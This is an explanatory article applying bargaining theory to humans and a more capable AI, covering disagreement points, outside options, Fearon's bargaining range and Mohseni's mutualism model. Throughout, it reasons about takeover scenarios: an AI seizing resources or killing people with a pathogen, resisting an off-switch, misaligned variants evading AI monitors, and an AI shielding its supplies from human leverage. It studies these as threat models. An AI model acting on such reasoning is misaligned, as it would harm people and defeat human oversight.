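# Disagreement points and outside options in bargaining between AI systems and weaker humans

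## What are disagreement points and outside options?

Bargaining theory is the part of game theory that studies how two parties divide the gains from an agreement. Both would rather have some agreement than none, but they want different ones. Suppose a homeowner would sell for as little as $300,000 and a buyer would pay up to $360,000. Any price in between leaves both better off, and the theory tries to predict which price they will agree on. Economists apply it to wage talks, lawsuits and trade between states, and in recent years researchers have also applied it to humans and advanced AI systems. A home buyer who dislikes the price cannot simply take the house, but a strong enough AI system may be able to take what humans have without paying, which raises the question of what humans would gain from a deal.

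Much of the outcome of a bargain depends on what each side would get without a deal. This can mean what a party lives on while the talks continue, what it gets by walking out, or what it would have had if the other party had never existed. These amounts can be very different, and they affect the bargain in different ways.

### Nash's solution

*The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950) formalized this question for two people who can collaborate for mutual benefit in more than one way. Its model consists of the set of payoff pairs they could reach by agreement and the disagreement point, which is the pair of payoffs they receive if they never reach a deal. Nash measured payoffs in utility, a number that represents how a party ranks outcomes and gambles over outcomes. When both payoffs are in a common unit such as money, the surplus is the amount by which a deal's total payoff exceeds the total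 at the disagreement point. In the house sale, the surplus is $60,000.

Nash did not describe any haggling. He listed properties that a reasonable settlement ought to have and asked which settlements have them. Osborne and Rubinstein (1990), in *Bargaining and markets*, set these out as four axioms:

- Efficiency: the parties never settle on a deal when another available deal would be better for both.
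- Symmetry: if the problem looks exactly the same from both sides, both get the same.
- Invariance: rescaling one party's utility, as one might switch a thermometer from Celsius to Fahrenheit, does not change the deal.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if the parties would pick a certain deal from a long menu, they pick it again from any shorter menu on which it still appears.

Exactly one rule satisfies all four. It selects the deal that maximises the product of the two parties' gains over the disagreement point:

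(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂)

Here u is a party's payoff from the deal and d is its payoff without one. To prove the result, we can rescale both utilities so that the disagreement point is (0, 0) and the deal with the largest product is (1, 1). No available pair of payoffs can then add up to more than 2, because a lottery between such a pair and (1, 1) could give a product above 1. So the set of deals fits inside a symmetric region whose edge is the line where payoffs add up to 2. Efficiency and symmetry make (1, 1) the solution for that larger region, and independence makes it the solution for the original set too.

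Nash's example is a swap between two people without money. Bill owns a book, a whip, a ball, a bat and a box, which together are worth 12 to him. Jack owns a pen, a toy, a knife and a hat, which together are worth 6 to him. The product of their gains is largest when Bill hands over everything but the box and Jack hands over everything but the hat. Bill ends up with 24 and Jack with 11, so their gains are 12 and 5. The theory gives no way to compare these gains, because each is based on a different person's preferences, so the larger number doesn't show that Bill got the better deal.

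When the parties bargain over money, and an extra dollar is worth the same to a party no matter how much it already has, the solution gives each party its disagreement payoff plus half the surplus. The house therefore sells for $330,000.

Osborne and Rubinstein call the efficiency and independence axioms problematic because both rest on assumptions about the bargaining process, which the theory leaves out. For example, if people settle disputes by compromising between their opening demands, a deal that nobody picks can still influence the one they do pick.

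Nash also assumed bargainers of equal skill, which is a poor description of humans facing a far more capable AI. The asymmetric version of his solution drops the symmetry axiom and weights the gains. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, applies it to humans (H) and an AI (A), so that the deal maximises

(u_H − d_H)^(1−p) × (u_A − d_A)^p

The weight p is the AI's bargaining power, a number between 0 and 1 that represents its patience, speed and ability to commit. With money payoffs, humans get d_H plus a fraction 1 − p of the surplus, which is a tenth when p = 0.9. As p approaches 1, their payoff falls towards d_H, so bargaining guarantees them only the disagreement payoff. In Mohseni's model, the AI's output drops abruptly once humans have too little to keep working, which violates one of the conditions of Nash's proof. Mohseni therefore adopts the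 formula as a modelling choice rather than deriving it from Nash's axioms.

### Where bargaining power comes from

In 1982, Ariel Rubinstein brought haggling back into the theory with a model of alternating offers, which *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) explains in detail. Two parties want to divide 100. One proposes a split, and the other either accepts or refuses and makes a counter-offer one round later, and so on without limit. The only drawback of refusing is the delay.

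Suppose each party values a dollar one round from now at 90 cents today. The responder will accept any offer at least as good as refusing and proposing in the next round. If a proposer can always secure x, refusing is worth 0.9x, so today's proposer must offer 0.9x and keeps the rest of the 100. That gives x = 100 − 0.9x, so the proposer gets about 52.6, the responder gets about 47.4, and they agree at once. As the rounds get shorter and a dollar next round becomes worth almost a dollar today, the advantage of going first disappears and each party's share approaches 50.

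Nash's formula also gives 50. *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) explains the match by showing that the outcome of alternating offers approaches the Nash solution as the pressure to agree becomes negligible, whether that pressure comes from impatience or from a risk that the talks collapse.

The more patient party gets a larger share. When rounds are very short and neither side gets anything until they agree, each party's share is inversely proportional to the rate at which it discounts the future. If humans discount at 9% a year and an AI at 1%, the AI gets nine tenths of the surplus (p = 0.9 in the notation above). The AI in this example gets that share through patience alone, with no weapon and no better alternative.

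### When an alternative changes the deal

An outside option is what a party gets by leaving the negotiation for good and doing something else, such as selling to another buyer or seizing the goods. It has quite different effects from a disagreement payoff, although many economists have entered it as the disagreement payoff.

Suppose Ana and Ben are equally patient and have 100 to divide. Ben has no alternative, and Ana has one worth 30. If the 30 is her disagreement payoff, she gets 30 plus half of the 70 surplus, so they split 65 to 35. If she gets the 30 only by leaving, they still split 50 to 50, as they would if she had no alternative. Ana can threaten to leave unless she gets 65, but Ben knows that she would get 30 by leaving and 50 by staying.

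A disagreement payoff differs from an outside option mainly in when Ana receives it. She gets the disagreement payoff for as long as she and Ben fail to agree, so she loses little by waiting and her refusals are believable. To take an outside option, she has to stop bargaining with Ben altogether.

| Ana's alternative | Her share if it is a disagreement payoff | Her share if it is an exit |
|---|---|---|
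| 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 30 | 65 | 50 |
| 50 | 75 | 50 |
| 60 | 80 | 60 |
| 90 | 95 | 90 |

Economists call this the outside option principle. A party's option to leave affects the deal only if it is worth more to that party than the deal they would otherwise reach, and then the other side need only match it. The 1989 survey by Binmore and colleagues applies the principle to strikes. The payoffs that belong in Nash's formula are the incomes of the firm and the workers during the strike. The pay workers could get in other jobs sets a minimum for the wage and otherwise has no effect.

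Wickelgren (2004), in *On the Misuse of the Nash Bargaining Solution in Law and Economics*, distinguishes the two by whether a party can enjoy the alternative and still return to the table. A seller who goes on living in the house during the talks has a disagreement payoff. A rival buyer's offer is an outside option, because accepting it ends the talks. Wickelgren uses a simplified version of an Oklahoma lawsuit to show that this distinction can greatly change the settlement. A mining company had promised to restore the topsoil on a farm, which would cost it $30,000 and was worth $8,000 to the farmer. If a court orders the work, the company will want to pay the farmer to waive it. Splitting the $22,000 surplus evenly would give the farmer $19,000. But the two sides can't bargain over the work once it is done, so insisting on it is an outside option, and the company only needs to offer $8,000.

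The principle has some experimental support. In *An outside option experiment*, Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989) found that it predicted real bargains well compared with the usual method of treating the exit as a disagreement payoff. Their subjects were students in London with no training in bargaining theory.

The same distinction applies to force. Powell's *Bargaining in the Shadow of Power* (1996) adds an outside option to Rubinstein's game by letting each party impose a settlement through legal, military or political means, at a cost. By Wickelgren's test, an AI's power is an outside option if the AI would use it to seize everything at once or eliminate humans, since nothing would be left to negotiate. If the AI would instead keep outbidding humans for land and energy for as long as the two sides had no agreement, its power lowers the humans' disagreement payoff, which worsens their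 terms even if the AI would never walk away.

The exit column of the table also assumes that Ben can always improve his offer before Ana leaves. Osborne and Rubinstein examine a variant in which Ana can leave right after Ben refuses her offer. An exit worth 30 still doesn't increase what she gets. But with an exit worth 60 and two very patient parties, she may get anything from about 60 to nearly the whole 100, because she can make her own offer take-it-or-leave-it. An AI that acts faster than humans can reply might well be in Ana's position, and its ability to take would then be worth more to it than the principle implies.

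In *Bargaining Foundations for the Outside Option Principle*, Abreu and Manea study a seller who can trade with either of two buyers, so the seller's outside option is a bargain with the other buyer. If one buyer values the good at 100 and the other at 30, the outside option principle predicts a price of 50. This prediction holds when everyone's behaviour depends only on the current state of the talks. When the parties can also respond to what happened earlier, a patient seller may get any price from 50 to 100.

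### The world before AI

The no-interaction baseline is what a party would have if the other party did not exist. For humans, this is their situation before AI. It is easy to confuse with the disagreement point because the two coincide in Nash's 1950 paper, which covers only cases where neither party can affect the other's well-being without consent. In Nash's example, if Bill and Jack fail to agree, each goes home with what he brought. In *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, published three years later, Nash extended the theory to situations involving threats, where a party can leave failed talks with less than it brought.

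The 1950 restriction also excludes an AI that can take things without consent. In Mohseni's model, humans who fail to reach a deal keep only a fraction 1 − δ of their pre-AI payoff. The lost fraction δ, called the cost of conflict, includes losses from fighting as well as land, energy and materials lost to the AI through competition. Suppose humans had 40 before AI and would drop to 20 without a deal, so that δ is one half. The AI would have 50 without a deal, and together the two could have 100. Even an equal split of the surplus of 30 leaves humans with 35. Both sides prefer this deal to no deal, but humans end up with less than the 40 they started with, even though there was no fighting.

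A claim that trade with AI would benefit both sides therefore needs a benchmark. Any voluntary deal offers both sides gains over the disagreement point, since a party that expected to lose by signing would not sign, but it need not offer gains over the pre-AI baseline. The two benchmarks are the same for humans if an AI would leave them alone when talks failed, because δ is then 0 and they keep what they had.

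The AI's baseline needs more careful definition because AI systems would not exist without humans. Mohseni sets it at what the AI could achieve with all the resources and no human contribution, a counterfactual about production rather than AI's origins. The world before AI is the standard people have in mind when they hope AI will leave humans better off, but Mohseni does not claim that it is the right moral standard.

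### Humans and AI as bargainers

Mohseni argues that bargaining theory requires only that humans and AI systems, as populations, have preferences that can differ, that each can affect the other's payoff, and that the division of resources depends on what would happen if cooperation stopped. They don't have to make offers or negotiate like two people at a table. Humans affect AI systems through the labour and chips they supply and the losses they can impose. AI systems affect humans through what they produce and what they use up. Disagreement means that the two sides stop cooperating, which need not involve war.

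Mohseni treats preferences as summaries of what the members of a population reliably do, whatever goes on inside them. This answers reasonably well the objection that software does not really want anything, but it helps less with unstable goals. Nash's utilities presuppose a party that can rank any two outcomes and whose rankings are consistent, so that if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C. If AI systems' choices change after retraining, there is no fixed payoff to put into the formula, and a deal made with one version may have little influence on what the next version does.

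Two-party models may also fit poorly because there are many AI systems, including copies and variants of the same model, and humans are divided into states, firms and individuals with opposed interests. Alternating offers between two parties lead to a single predicted division. When three patient parties must all consent, however, any division can be an equilibrium, as Osborne and Rubinstein show with an example by the economist Avner Shaked, because a party that refuses an unexpected offer can expect a reward in the next round. Humans can also lose by being divided. In Mohseni's model, if the AI can buy what it needs from any of several identical human groups, they undercut one another until each gets only its disagreement payoff. Competition among AI systems for human partners raises the human share again, but never above the fraction of the AI's output that depends on human cooperation.

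If AI systems remain tools without goals of their own, the second party is whoever controls them, and the same formulas describe a bargain between those people and everyone else.

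## How much can humans get from an AI that could take everything?

An AI strong enough to take what humans have may still prefer to settle with them, because fighting usually destroys equipment, delays other projects and carries some risk of defeat. Settling avoids these losses, which gives a weaker party something to bargain over, and political scientists have a standard model of how much it is worth. The model comes from *Rationalist Explanations for War*, in which Fearon (1995) asks why states go to war when both would be better off settling beforehand. Fearon attributes these wars to hidden information and to promises that states cannot trust each other to keep. But Fearon first works out which settlements both sides would prefer to fighting, and that step can also be applied to an AI and humans.

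### The bargaining range

Suppose an AI and humans dispute one unit of resources. If they fight, the AI wins all of it with probability w, and humans win all of it with probability 1 − w. Whoever wins, fighting leaves the AI worse off by c and humans worse off by k. On average, a fight is worth w − c to the AI and 1 − w − k to humans.

Humans prefer any share above 1 − w − k to fighting. The AI will settle as long as it keeps at least w − c, so it accepts any human share up to 1 − w + c. Both sides therefore accept a deal when

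1 − w − k ≤ human share ≤ 1 − w + c

This range has width c + k, the total that fighting would waste. If fighting wastes anything, some division is better for both sides than a fight.

Let w be 0.8 and both costs 0.1. A fight is worth 0.7 to the AI and 0.1 to humans, so the human share lies between 0.1 and 0.3. The Nash solution, with the fight as the disagreement point, gives each side half of the 0.2 surplus, so humans end up with 0.2 and the AI with 0.8. If the AI's bargaining power p is 0.9, humans get a tenth of the surplus and end up with 0.12.

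However well humans negotiate, they can't get more than 1 − w + c, which is their chance of winning plus the AI's cost of fighting, because the AI would rather fight than give them more. If a war would hurt humans more, they will accept less, but this limit stays the same.

When the AI is certain to win, the ceiling is c. In Mohseni's model, an AI that needs nothing from humans will concede a share of at most γ, its whole loss from failed bargaining as a fraction of its full output. This is the same ceiling, because γ corresponds to 1 − w + c here. A given amount of damage is a smaller fraction of a larger output. If humans can destroy 2 units of an output of 100, that damage supports a share of 2%, but if output grows to 1,000 and humans can still destroy only 2 units, it supports a share of 0.2%.

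In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein compares the extreme case to humans stepping on ant-hills. The stronger side loses so little that models of strategic conflict no longer apply, so Goldstein limits the analysis to AI systems with roughly human-level power.

### Why humans may get nothing

Now suppose the AI would win a fight with probability 0.99, and the fight would do damage worth 0.02 to the AI and 0.05 to humans. A fight is then worth 0.97 to the AI, so it would concede up to 0.03 to avoid one. To humans, a fight is worth 0.01 − 0.05 = −0.04. They would do better to hand over everything than to fight, because they would almost certainly lose the resources anyway and would suffer the damage as well. Since a share can't be negative, the deals both sides would accept give humans between 0 and 0.03.

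The Nash solution gives humans a share of zero, rather than the midpoint of 0.015, because it maximizes the product of the two sides' gains compared with fighting. At a human share of zero, humans gain 0.04 and the AI gains 0.03, so the product is 0.0012. At a share of 0.015, the gains are 0.055 and 0.015, and the product is only about 0.0008. The product would be highest if the gains were equal, but that would require a human share of −0.005. Humans can't give up more than they have, so zero is the best available share by Nash's formula.

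In general, the humans' equal-gains share is 1 − w + (c − k)/2, as long as this isn't negative. This is their chance of winning plus half the difference between the AI's cost and theirs, so they get less than their chance of winning when their cost is higher. With costs of 0.02 for the AI and 0.05 for humans, humans need a better than 1.5% chance of winning to get anything.

It is also doubtful that the AI would concede up to 0.03 in this case, because it would do so only if it expected a fight, and humans who prefer surrender to fighting give it little reason to expect one. Baliga and Sjöström (2024), in *Causes of War*, avoid this problem in their bargaining game by assuming that each side would rather fight than get nothing. That assumption is natural for two states of similar strength, but it fails here. They also show that both sides would rather divide things in proportion to their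 chances of winning than go to war. Such a division would give humans 0.01, but an AI that expects humans to surrender would have no selfish reason to accept even that.

The zero also depends on how the model represents damage. In Fearon's version, each side suffers a loss from fighting whether it wins or not. Powell, in *War as a Commitment Problem*, instead has fighting destroy a fraction d of the prize, and Goldstein uses this version for AI and humans. The losing side then gets zero rather than a negative payoff, so a fight is worth (1 − w)(1 − d) to humans, which is never negative.

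Suppose fighting destroys 0.07 of the prize, the same total waste as before, and the AI again wins with probability 0.99. A fight is now worth about 0.009 to humans and 0.921 to the AI, and the equal-gains split gives humans about 0.044. Humans do better than in Fearon's version because nearly all of the waste now falls on the AI, which will probably own whatever is left. Their share therefore depends heavily on whether a war would ruin the prize or injure the losers. If the AI could kill people with a pathogen and leave the power stations running, the situation would be close to the case in which humans get nothing. Humans would have more bargaining power if they could wreck the power stations before losing them.

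### Taking once or taking continuously

Fearon calls war an outside option, while Baliga and Sjöström treat it as the disagreement outcome. This choice can greatly affect where in the bargaining range the parties settle, but it doesn't change the range itself, which depends only on what fighting is worth to each side.

Suppose expropriation would give the AI 90 out of 100, waste the other 10 and leave humans with nothing. If the AI can expropriate only once and permanently, doing so ends the bargaining and is therefore an outside option. By the outside option principle, humans then only have to offer the AI 90, and they keep 10.

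Suppose the AI already occupies the land and gets 90 from it each year, because human sabotage costs it the other 10. If the two sides bargain over ending the sabotage, the AI's disagreement payoff is 90, so they split the surplus of 10 equally and humans get 5. Humans do better when the AI has not yet seized the land and a seizure would be final, because the AI then gets nothing while it bargains.

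The terms also depend on who can make a final offer. Powell shows that when one side makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer, the other gets only what it could expect from fighting, and the proposer keeps everything that fighting would have destroyed. If the AI makes the offer in the example above, humans get nothing or almost nothing. The table shows the human share out of 100 under each procedure, for equally patient parties.

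| How the parties settle | AI can take 90 of 100 | w = 0.8, costs 10 and 10 | w = 0.99, costs 2 and 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI makes a final offer | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Equal gains, with conflict as the disagreement point | 5 | 20 | 0 |
| Alternating offers, with conflict as an exit | 10 | 30 | 3 |
| Humans make a final offer | 10 | 30 | 3 |

The 3s in the last column hold only if the AI believes that humans would resist, even though resisting would leave humans worse off than surrendering. If the AI acts too fast for humans to improve their offers, the outcome in the third row moves towards the outcome in the first row.

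In the first column, the AI gets at least 90 under every procedure, and the parties are bargaining only over the 10 that expropriation would waste. If humans receive half of this surplus, they get 5, a twentieth of the total. If the AI could take 99 of 100, half of the surplus would be 0.5. So we can infer very little about how much humans would keep from the fact that both sides gain by avoiding conflict. Humans would keep more if expropriation were more destructive, but an AI that is good at most things would probably also be good at expropriating without much waste.

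In Fearon's model, the two sides divide a fixed prize. If humans and the AI could produce more together than the AI could produce alone, the surplus would include that extra output, and humans might get a good deal more.

### Stakes that nobody can divide

The model assumes that the parties can divide the prize as finely as they like. Suppose w is 0.8 and the acceptable human shares run from 0.1 to 0.3, but one side has to get the whole prize. The human share can then only be 0 or 1, and neither is in the range.

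Fearon's example of an indivisible issue is the dispute over which prince would take the Spanish throne, which led to the Franco-Prussian war. The two candidates could have taken turns, but probably nobody thought of it. Baliga and Sjöström cite work by the political scientist Ron Hassner on sacred places, where each side may accept nothing short of complete victory. But Fearon doubts that many issues are indivisible by nature, because states can usually add money to a deal or link one dispute to another. The United States, for example, bought both Louisiana and Alaska.

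Even when the prize can't be divided, there can still be a deal that both sides prefer to fighting. Powell points out that the parties could hold a lottery with the same odds as the war. In the example, humans would get the prize with probability 0.2 and the AI with probability 0.8. Each would be better off by 0.1 on average because they would avoid the losses from fighting. Fearon mentions that Mafia dons seem to have avoided wars in a similar way, by using lotteries to allocate construction contracts among families. But a lottery works only if the loser respects the result. If humans won the draw, the AI could still attack, with the same 80% chance of winning as before.

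An AI's off-switch may be an all-or-nothing stake, since humans either can turn the system off or can't. Goldstein expects compromise over it to be unusually difficult for a different reason: accepting an off-switch also makes an AI less powerful.

### When a share has to keep people alive

So far, a share of 0.02 has counted as twice as good as a share of 0.01. This can't be right if humans need some minimum share to survive.

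Suppose first that the minimum is low, so humans can live on 0.02, and that they value survival so much that they won't gamble with it to get more. If defeat means extinction and the AI would win with probability 0.8, they will accept 0.02 to avoid a fight. Without the concern for survival, they would have held out for at least 0.1. The AI would still concede up to 0.3, because that limit depends only on its own payoffs. Fearon notes that risk aversion tends to widen the bargaining range. Here it lowers the bottom of the range and leaves the top unchanged, so an AI that could make a final offer would offer 0.02.

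A high minimum creates the opposite problem. Suppose humans need a share of 0.05 to survive, and the AI would win a fight with probability 0.99 and concede at most 0.03. Then no guaranteed share is both large enough for humans to survive and small enough for the AI to accept. Humans would die if they accepted zero but would have a 1% chance of living if they fought, so they would fight. In the earlier example with the same odds, they would have given up everything.

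Powell's argument about lotteries applies here too. If the AI gave humans a share of 0.05 with probability 0.6, it would give up 0.03 on average, and humans would have a 60% chance of survival instead of 1%. If the need for land and energy is proportional to population, a guaranteed share of 0.03 could instead support three fifths of humanity. This might count as a successful bargain in a model that treats humans as one party, but the remaining two fifths would have no reason to agree to it.

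The AI's payoffs may also have a threshold. If its goal requires nearly all the resources, a guaranteed share of 0.97 may be almost worthless to it, and it may prefer a 99% chance of getting everything. Fearon excludes such preferences by assuming that neither side likes to gamble over the stakes. He argues that few state leaders have wanted to risk their regimes this way, but that is weak evidence about AI systems.

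### A victor that needs living humans

The calculations above also assume that the prize is worth as much to the AI without humans as with them. Suppose instead that living humans supply part of its value, and only a fraction v would remain if they were dead. A war of extermination is then worth wv − c to the AI, and the largest share humans can get rises to 1 − wv + c. With w = 0.99, c = 0.02 and v = 0.5, the AI would concede up to 0.525 of the prize, compared with 0.03 when v is 1.

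However, an AI that needs humans alive could still conquer them. In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, Thompson (2025) examines a misaligned AI that gives no weight to human welfare and rules over people who have nowhere else to go. Thompson borrows the idea of an "encompassing interest" from the economist Mancur Olson's work on autocrats. The less humans produce, the less the AI can take, so a sufficiently patient AI takes only part of their output. This protects humans from extermination, but the AI sets their share to maximise its own income over time, without bargaining with them.

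Thompson argues that even if the AI has no long-term stake in humanity, humans could refuse to produce anything beyond what they need to subsist. The AI can't steal goods that don't exist yet, so it would have to pay for them in advance. This gives humans some leverage even against an AI that could seize everything they already own.

Both of Thompson's arguments depend on human output being hard to replace. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) discusses the related point that predators would harm themselves by hunting their prey to extinction. It suggests that an invasive species is a better comparison, because predators and prey occupy different niches, while developers design AI systems to do what humans do. To the extent that they succeed, v approaches 1, and in the example the ceiling on the human share falls back towards 0.03.

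## Can a deal that benefits both sides leave humans worse off than before AI?

Humans could end up with a small share of resources and still be no worse off than before AI. If AI made land, energy and machines ten times as productive, people might live as well on a tenth of them as they used to on all of them. To judge a deal, we need to know how big the human share is, what humans had before AI, and how much of that the smaller share could now provide.

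Biologists call a relationship between two species a mutualism if each does better than it would without the other. Many people hope that humans and AI will have such a relationship because each will need the other. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson, for example, argues that people keep their bargaining power as long as production requires them. In a November 2026 preprint, Mohseni uses a model to ask whether this mutual need could keep humans better off than before AI, even if the AI cared nothing about them.

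### The payoffs and the two benchmarks

In the model, humans and an AI divide one unit of resources. Humans get a share x, between 0 and 1, and the AI gets the rest. The human payoff is

1 − e^(−sx)

where s measures how productive resources are in human hands. The payoff is 0 when humans have nothing. It rises quickly at first and then levels off towards 1, so each extra acre or kilowatt adds less than the one before.

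Before AI, humans had everything (x = 1) and s was 1, so their no-interaction baseline is 1 − e^(−1), or about 0.632. AI raises s, and humans then need a share of only 1/s to match that baseline, because sx is still 1. If s is 10, for example, they need a share of 0.1.

The AI's output depends on its capability, κ (kappa), which is what it could produce from all the resources with full human cooperation. It also depends on whether humans get at least the upkeep share, the minimum that keeps their labour, institutions and infrastructure going. The AI produces κ(1 − x) if they do, but only θκ(1 − x) if they don't, where θ is its independence. An AI with θ = 0.5 loses half its output if it lets human society run down.

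The AI's payoff combines its own output with human welfare:

(1 − α) × output + α × human payoff

An AI with alignment α = 0 gives humans resources only when it gets something in return or avoids a loss. For such an AI, the two benchmarks are:

| | Humans | AI |
|---|---|---|
| No-interaction baseline | 0.632 | θκ |
| Disagreement point | (1 − δ) × 0.632 | (θ − γ)κ |

Humans would lose δ in a conflict, and the AI would lose γ. The parties settle on the asymmetric Nash solution, with weight p on the AI's gain.

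Suppose s = 10, θ = 0.5, δ = 0.5, the upkeep share is 0.02, and humans have no way to damage the AI, so γ = 0. Without a deal, humans get 0.316 and the AI gets 0.5κ. A share of 0.038 would also give humans 0.316, so they accept any larger share. The AI accepts any human share up to 0.5. Any human share between 0.038 and 0.5 is therefore better for both sides than no deal, but a share below 0.1 leaves humans worse off than they were before AI.

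At a human share of 0.05, for instance, the AI gets 0.95κ, almost twice what it would produce alone. Humans get 0.393, which is more than the 0.316 they would get without a deal but almost two fifths less than they had before AI. They would still be right to accept, because refusing would not bring back the world before AI.

### How much leverage humans have

An AI that doesn't care about humans gets κ(1 − x) from a deal and κ(θ − γ) without one. It therefore prefers the deal only if x is below 1 − θ + γ. Since humans need a share of 1/s to be as well off as before, they can be better off than before only if

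1/s < 1 − θ + γ

The right-hand side is human leverage, which consists of the fraction of output the AI would lose without human cooperation (1 − θ) and the fraction humans could destroy if bargaining failed (γ).

In the example, leverage is 0.5 and humans need 0.1 to be as well off as before AI, so there is plenty of room for a good deal. If θ rises to 0.95, leverage falls to 0.05, and humans can't get back to their earlier position however well they negotiate. If they could also destroy 0.06 of the AI's output, leverage would be 0.11, just enough to get them back there.

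In that last case, though, the AI would end up with at most 0.9κ, less than the 0.95κ it could have produced in a world without humans. Mohseni doesn't count this as mutualism, since only one side gains from the other's existence. Humans would have kept their standard of living only by remaining dangerous, and the AI would have a continuing reason to look for ways to make them less dangerous.

Capability doesn't appear in the inequality. If κ goes up a thousandfold while θ and γ stay the same, the AI produces a thousand times as much both with and without humans, so it will concede the same share. An extremely capable AI could therefore still be a good trading partner, as long as it stayed dependent on humans. We also can't determine whether humans still have leverage by measuring capability alone.

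Higher human productivity helps too. With s = 100, humans need a share of only 0.01. Exchange could then keep both sides above their baselines until θ reached 0.98, when the AI would lose as much from the upkeep share of 0.02 as it gained from human cooperation. But if θ is 1 and γ is 0, no value of s is high enough, because the AI gains nothing from humans and loses output on every unit of resources it leaves them.

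### What a powerful bargainer leaves

Leverage makes a good deal for humans possible, but whether they get one depends on the AI's bargaining power, p. As p approaches 1, the AI pushes humans down to their disagreement payoff or the payoff from the upkeep share, whichever is larger. It doesn't give them less than the upkeep share because it would then lose their cooperation.

In the example, the upkeep share of 0.02 is worth 0.181 to humans, and their disagreement payoff is 0.316. They get the larger amount, 0.316, which is half of the 0.632 they had before AI. If the upkeep share were 0.06, they would get 0.451, which is still less than they had before AI. The AI would be giving them more than the minimum they would accept, much as a factory owner pays for maintenance.

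The table shows the human payoff in the same example at different levels of independence and bargaining power. The figure to compare with is 0.632.

| Independence θ | p = 0.5 | p = 0.9 | p close to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.92 | 0.66 | 0.32 |
| 0.5 | 0.84 | 0.53 | 0.32 |
| 0.8 | 0.65 | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| 0.9 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.32 |

With equal bargaining power (θ = 0.5), humans are better off than before AI until the AI is quite independent, with p above about 0.82. A difference in patience alone could raise p to that level.

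In the top row of the last column, humans are left with only 0.32 even though the AI can produce nothing without them. They have a great deal to withhold, but p near 1 means that they are much worse than the AI at holding out, so they settle for little more than they would get if talks failed.

Mohseni considers a hypothetical path on which κ, θ, δ and p all rise together while s stays at 3, so that humans need a third of the resources. A deal that would leave both sides above their baselines exists until θ reaches two thirds. But humans stop getting such a deal when θ is about 0.34, because the AI's bargaining power has grown too much. At that point, the AI would still lose about two thirds of its output without humans.

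Mohseni also solved the model for 16,384 combinations of parameters. For an AI with no alignment, a deal that would leave both sides above their baselines existed in 62.3% of cases, but the bargaining solution produced one in only 36.8%. The rate was 99.6% where independence, bargaining power and the human cost of conflict were all low, and 4.1% where all three were high. These figures depend on the parameter ranges Mohseni chose, so they are not real-world probabilities.

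The model probably understates how much the AI would give humans in practice, because it assumes that humans are fully productive once they get the upkeep share and that giving them more adds nothing to the AI's output. If better-off people were also better workers, inventors or customers, even an AI with no concern for them would have a reason to give them more than the minimum. Employers sometimes pay above the going rate for this reason. But the effect would disappear as the AI came to need human work less.

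### When only alignment is left

Once θ = 1 and γ = 0, humans have no leverage. An AI will then leave them better off than they were before AI only if it values their welfare enough to give up some of its own output.

Take s = 10 again. To let humans have the share of 0.1 that they need, the AI gives up 0.1κ of output, and humans get a payoff of 0.632. The AI is better off doing this only if

α × 0.632 > (1 − α) × 0.1κ

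At a capability of 100, α has to exceed about 0.94, and at 1,000, about 0.994. This calculation uses only the definition of mutualism, so it holds for any bargaining rule and any p.

These values are minimums because they only ensure that the AI prefers giving humans 0.1 to giving them nothing. An AI with nearly all the bargaining power would choose the human share it likes best, which might be smaller than 0.1. It would increase that share only while it values the next bit of resources more in human hands than in its own. At a share of 0.1, extra resources raise the human payoff at a rate of s/e, or about 3.68, if humans get them, and the AI's output at a rate of κ if the AI keeps them. The AI therefore stops short of 0.1 unless α exceeds κ/(κ + 3.68), which is about 0.965 at a capability of 100 and 0.996 at 1,000.

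An AI could also become worse for humans as its capability grows, even if its values stay the same. With α = 0.97 and a capability of 100, it would choose a human share of about 0.117, giving humans 0.69, a little more than they had before AI. With the same α and a capability of 1,000, it would prefer to give them nothing, leaving them with the 0.316 they get when bargaining fails.

Training might also make an AI care about something that only resembles human welfare, such as a satisfaction score. Mohseni shows that such an AI bargains like one with a lower α. If the score moves only half as much as human welfare does, an AI with α = 0.97 behaves as if its α were about 0.94. If that AI had a capability of 100 and nearly all the bargaining power, humans would end up worse off than before AI.

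The discussion so far has assumed a single AI. If there are many variants, the generous ones may lose ground to the others. Suppose aligned variants leave humans a tenth of their resources, misaligned variants keep everything, and each variant spreads in proportion to what it keeps. In Mohseni's analysis, misaligned variants then spread unless the expected penalty for misalignment is at least a tenth of their resources. Monitors that catch half of them and confiscate 30% of what they hold would impose an expected penalty of 15%, which is enough to stop the spread. But if the monitors are themselves AI systems from the same population, detection gets worse as misalignment spreads. With these numbers, misaligned variants take over once they hold more than a third of the population's resources.

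The assumption about spreading is questionable because people currently decide which models to copy and which to retire. Mohseni counts retirement by developers as a penalty, so the result leaves open that developers could keep a population aligned. It implies that they would have to keep retiring variants and be able to tell which ones to retire.

### Does leverage shrink as AI improves?

This would matter much less if humans kept their leverage. Mohseni assumes that they will lose it as AI becomes more capable, with θ rising and γ falling, but doesn't derive this from the model.

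The case for a rising θ is that AI may eventually do all the work people do, and robots may take over the supply chain for computing. *AGI and War*, an essay about why the powerful now prefer trade to conquest, points out that most of the value of production currently goes to human labour, so an attacker who killed the people would destroy most of what was worth having. However, economists have modelled economies in which new tasks for people keep appearing as machines take over the old ones. If that happened with AI, θ might never reach 1, and Mohseni accepts that exchange could then keep protecting humans.

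Some kinds of damage that humans can do grow with the AI's output, whereas the case for a falling γ assumes that the damage stays fixed. If humans could cut power to every data centre, they would destroy the same fraction of the AI's output whether it had ten data centres or ten thousand. Control over the few factories that make a part every AI system needs would have a similar effect. Laws and courts can also count towards γ if the AI can't escape the penalties. So γ falls only if the AI spreads out its supplies, protects them or takes control of the means of cutting them off. A capable AI would have good reason to do these things, though humans could try to stop it while they still had leverage.

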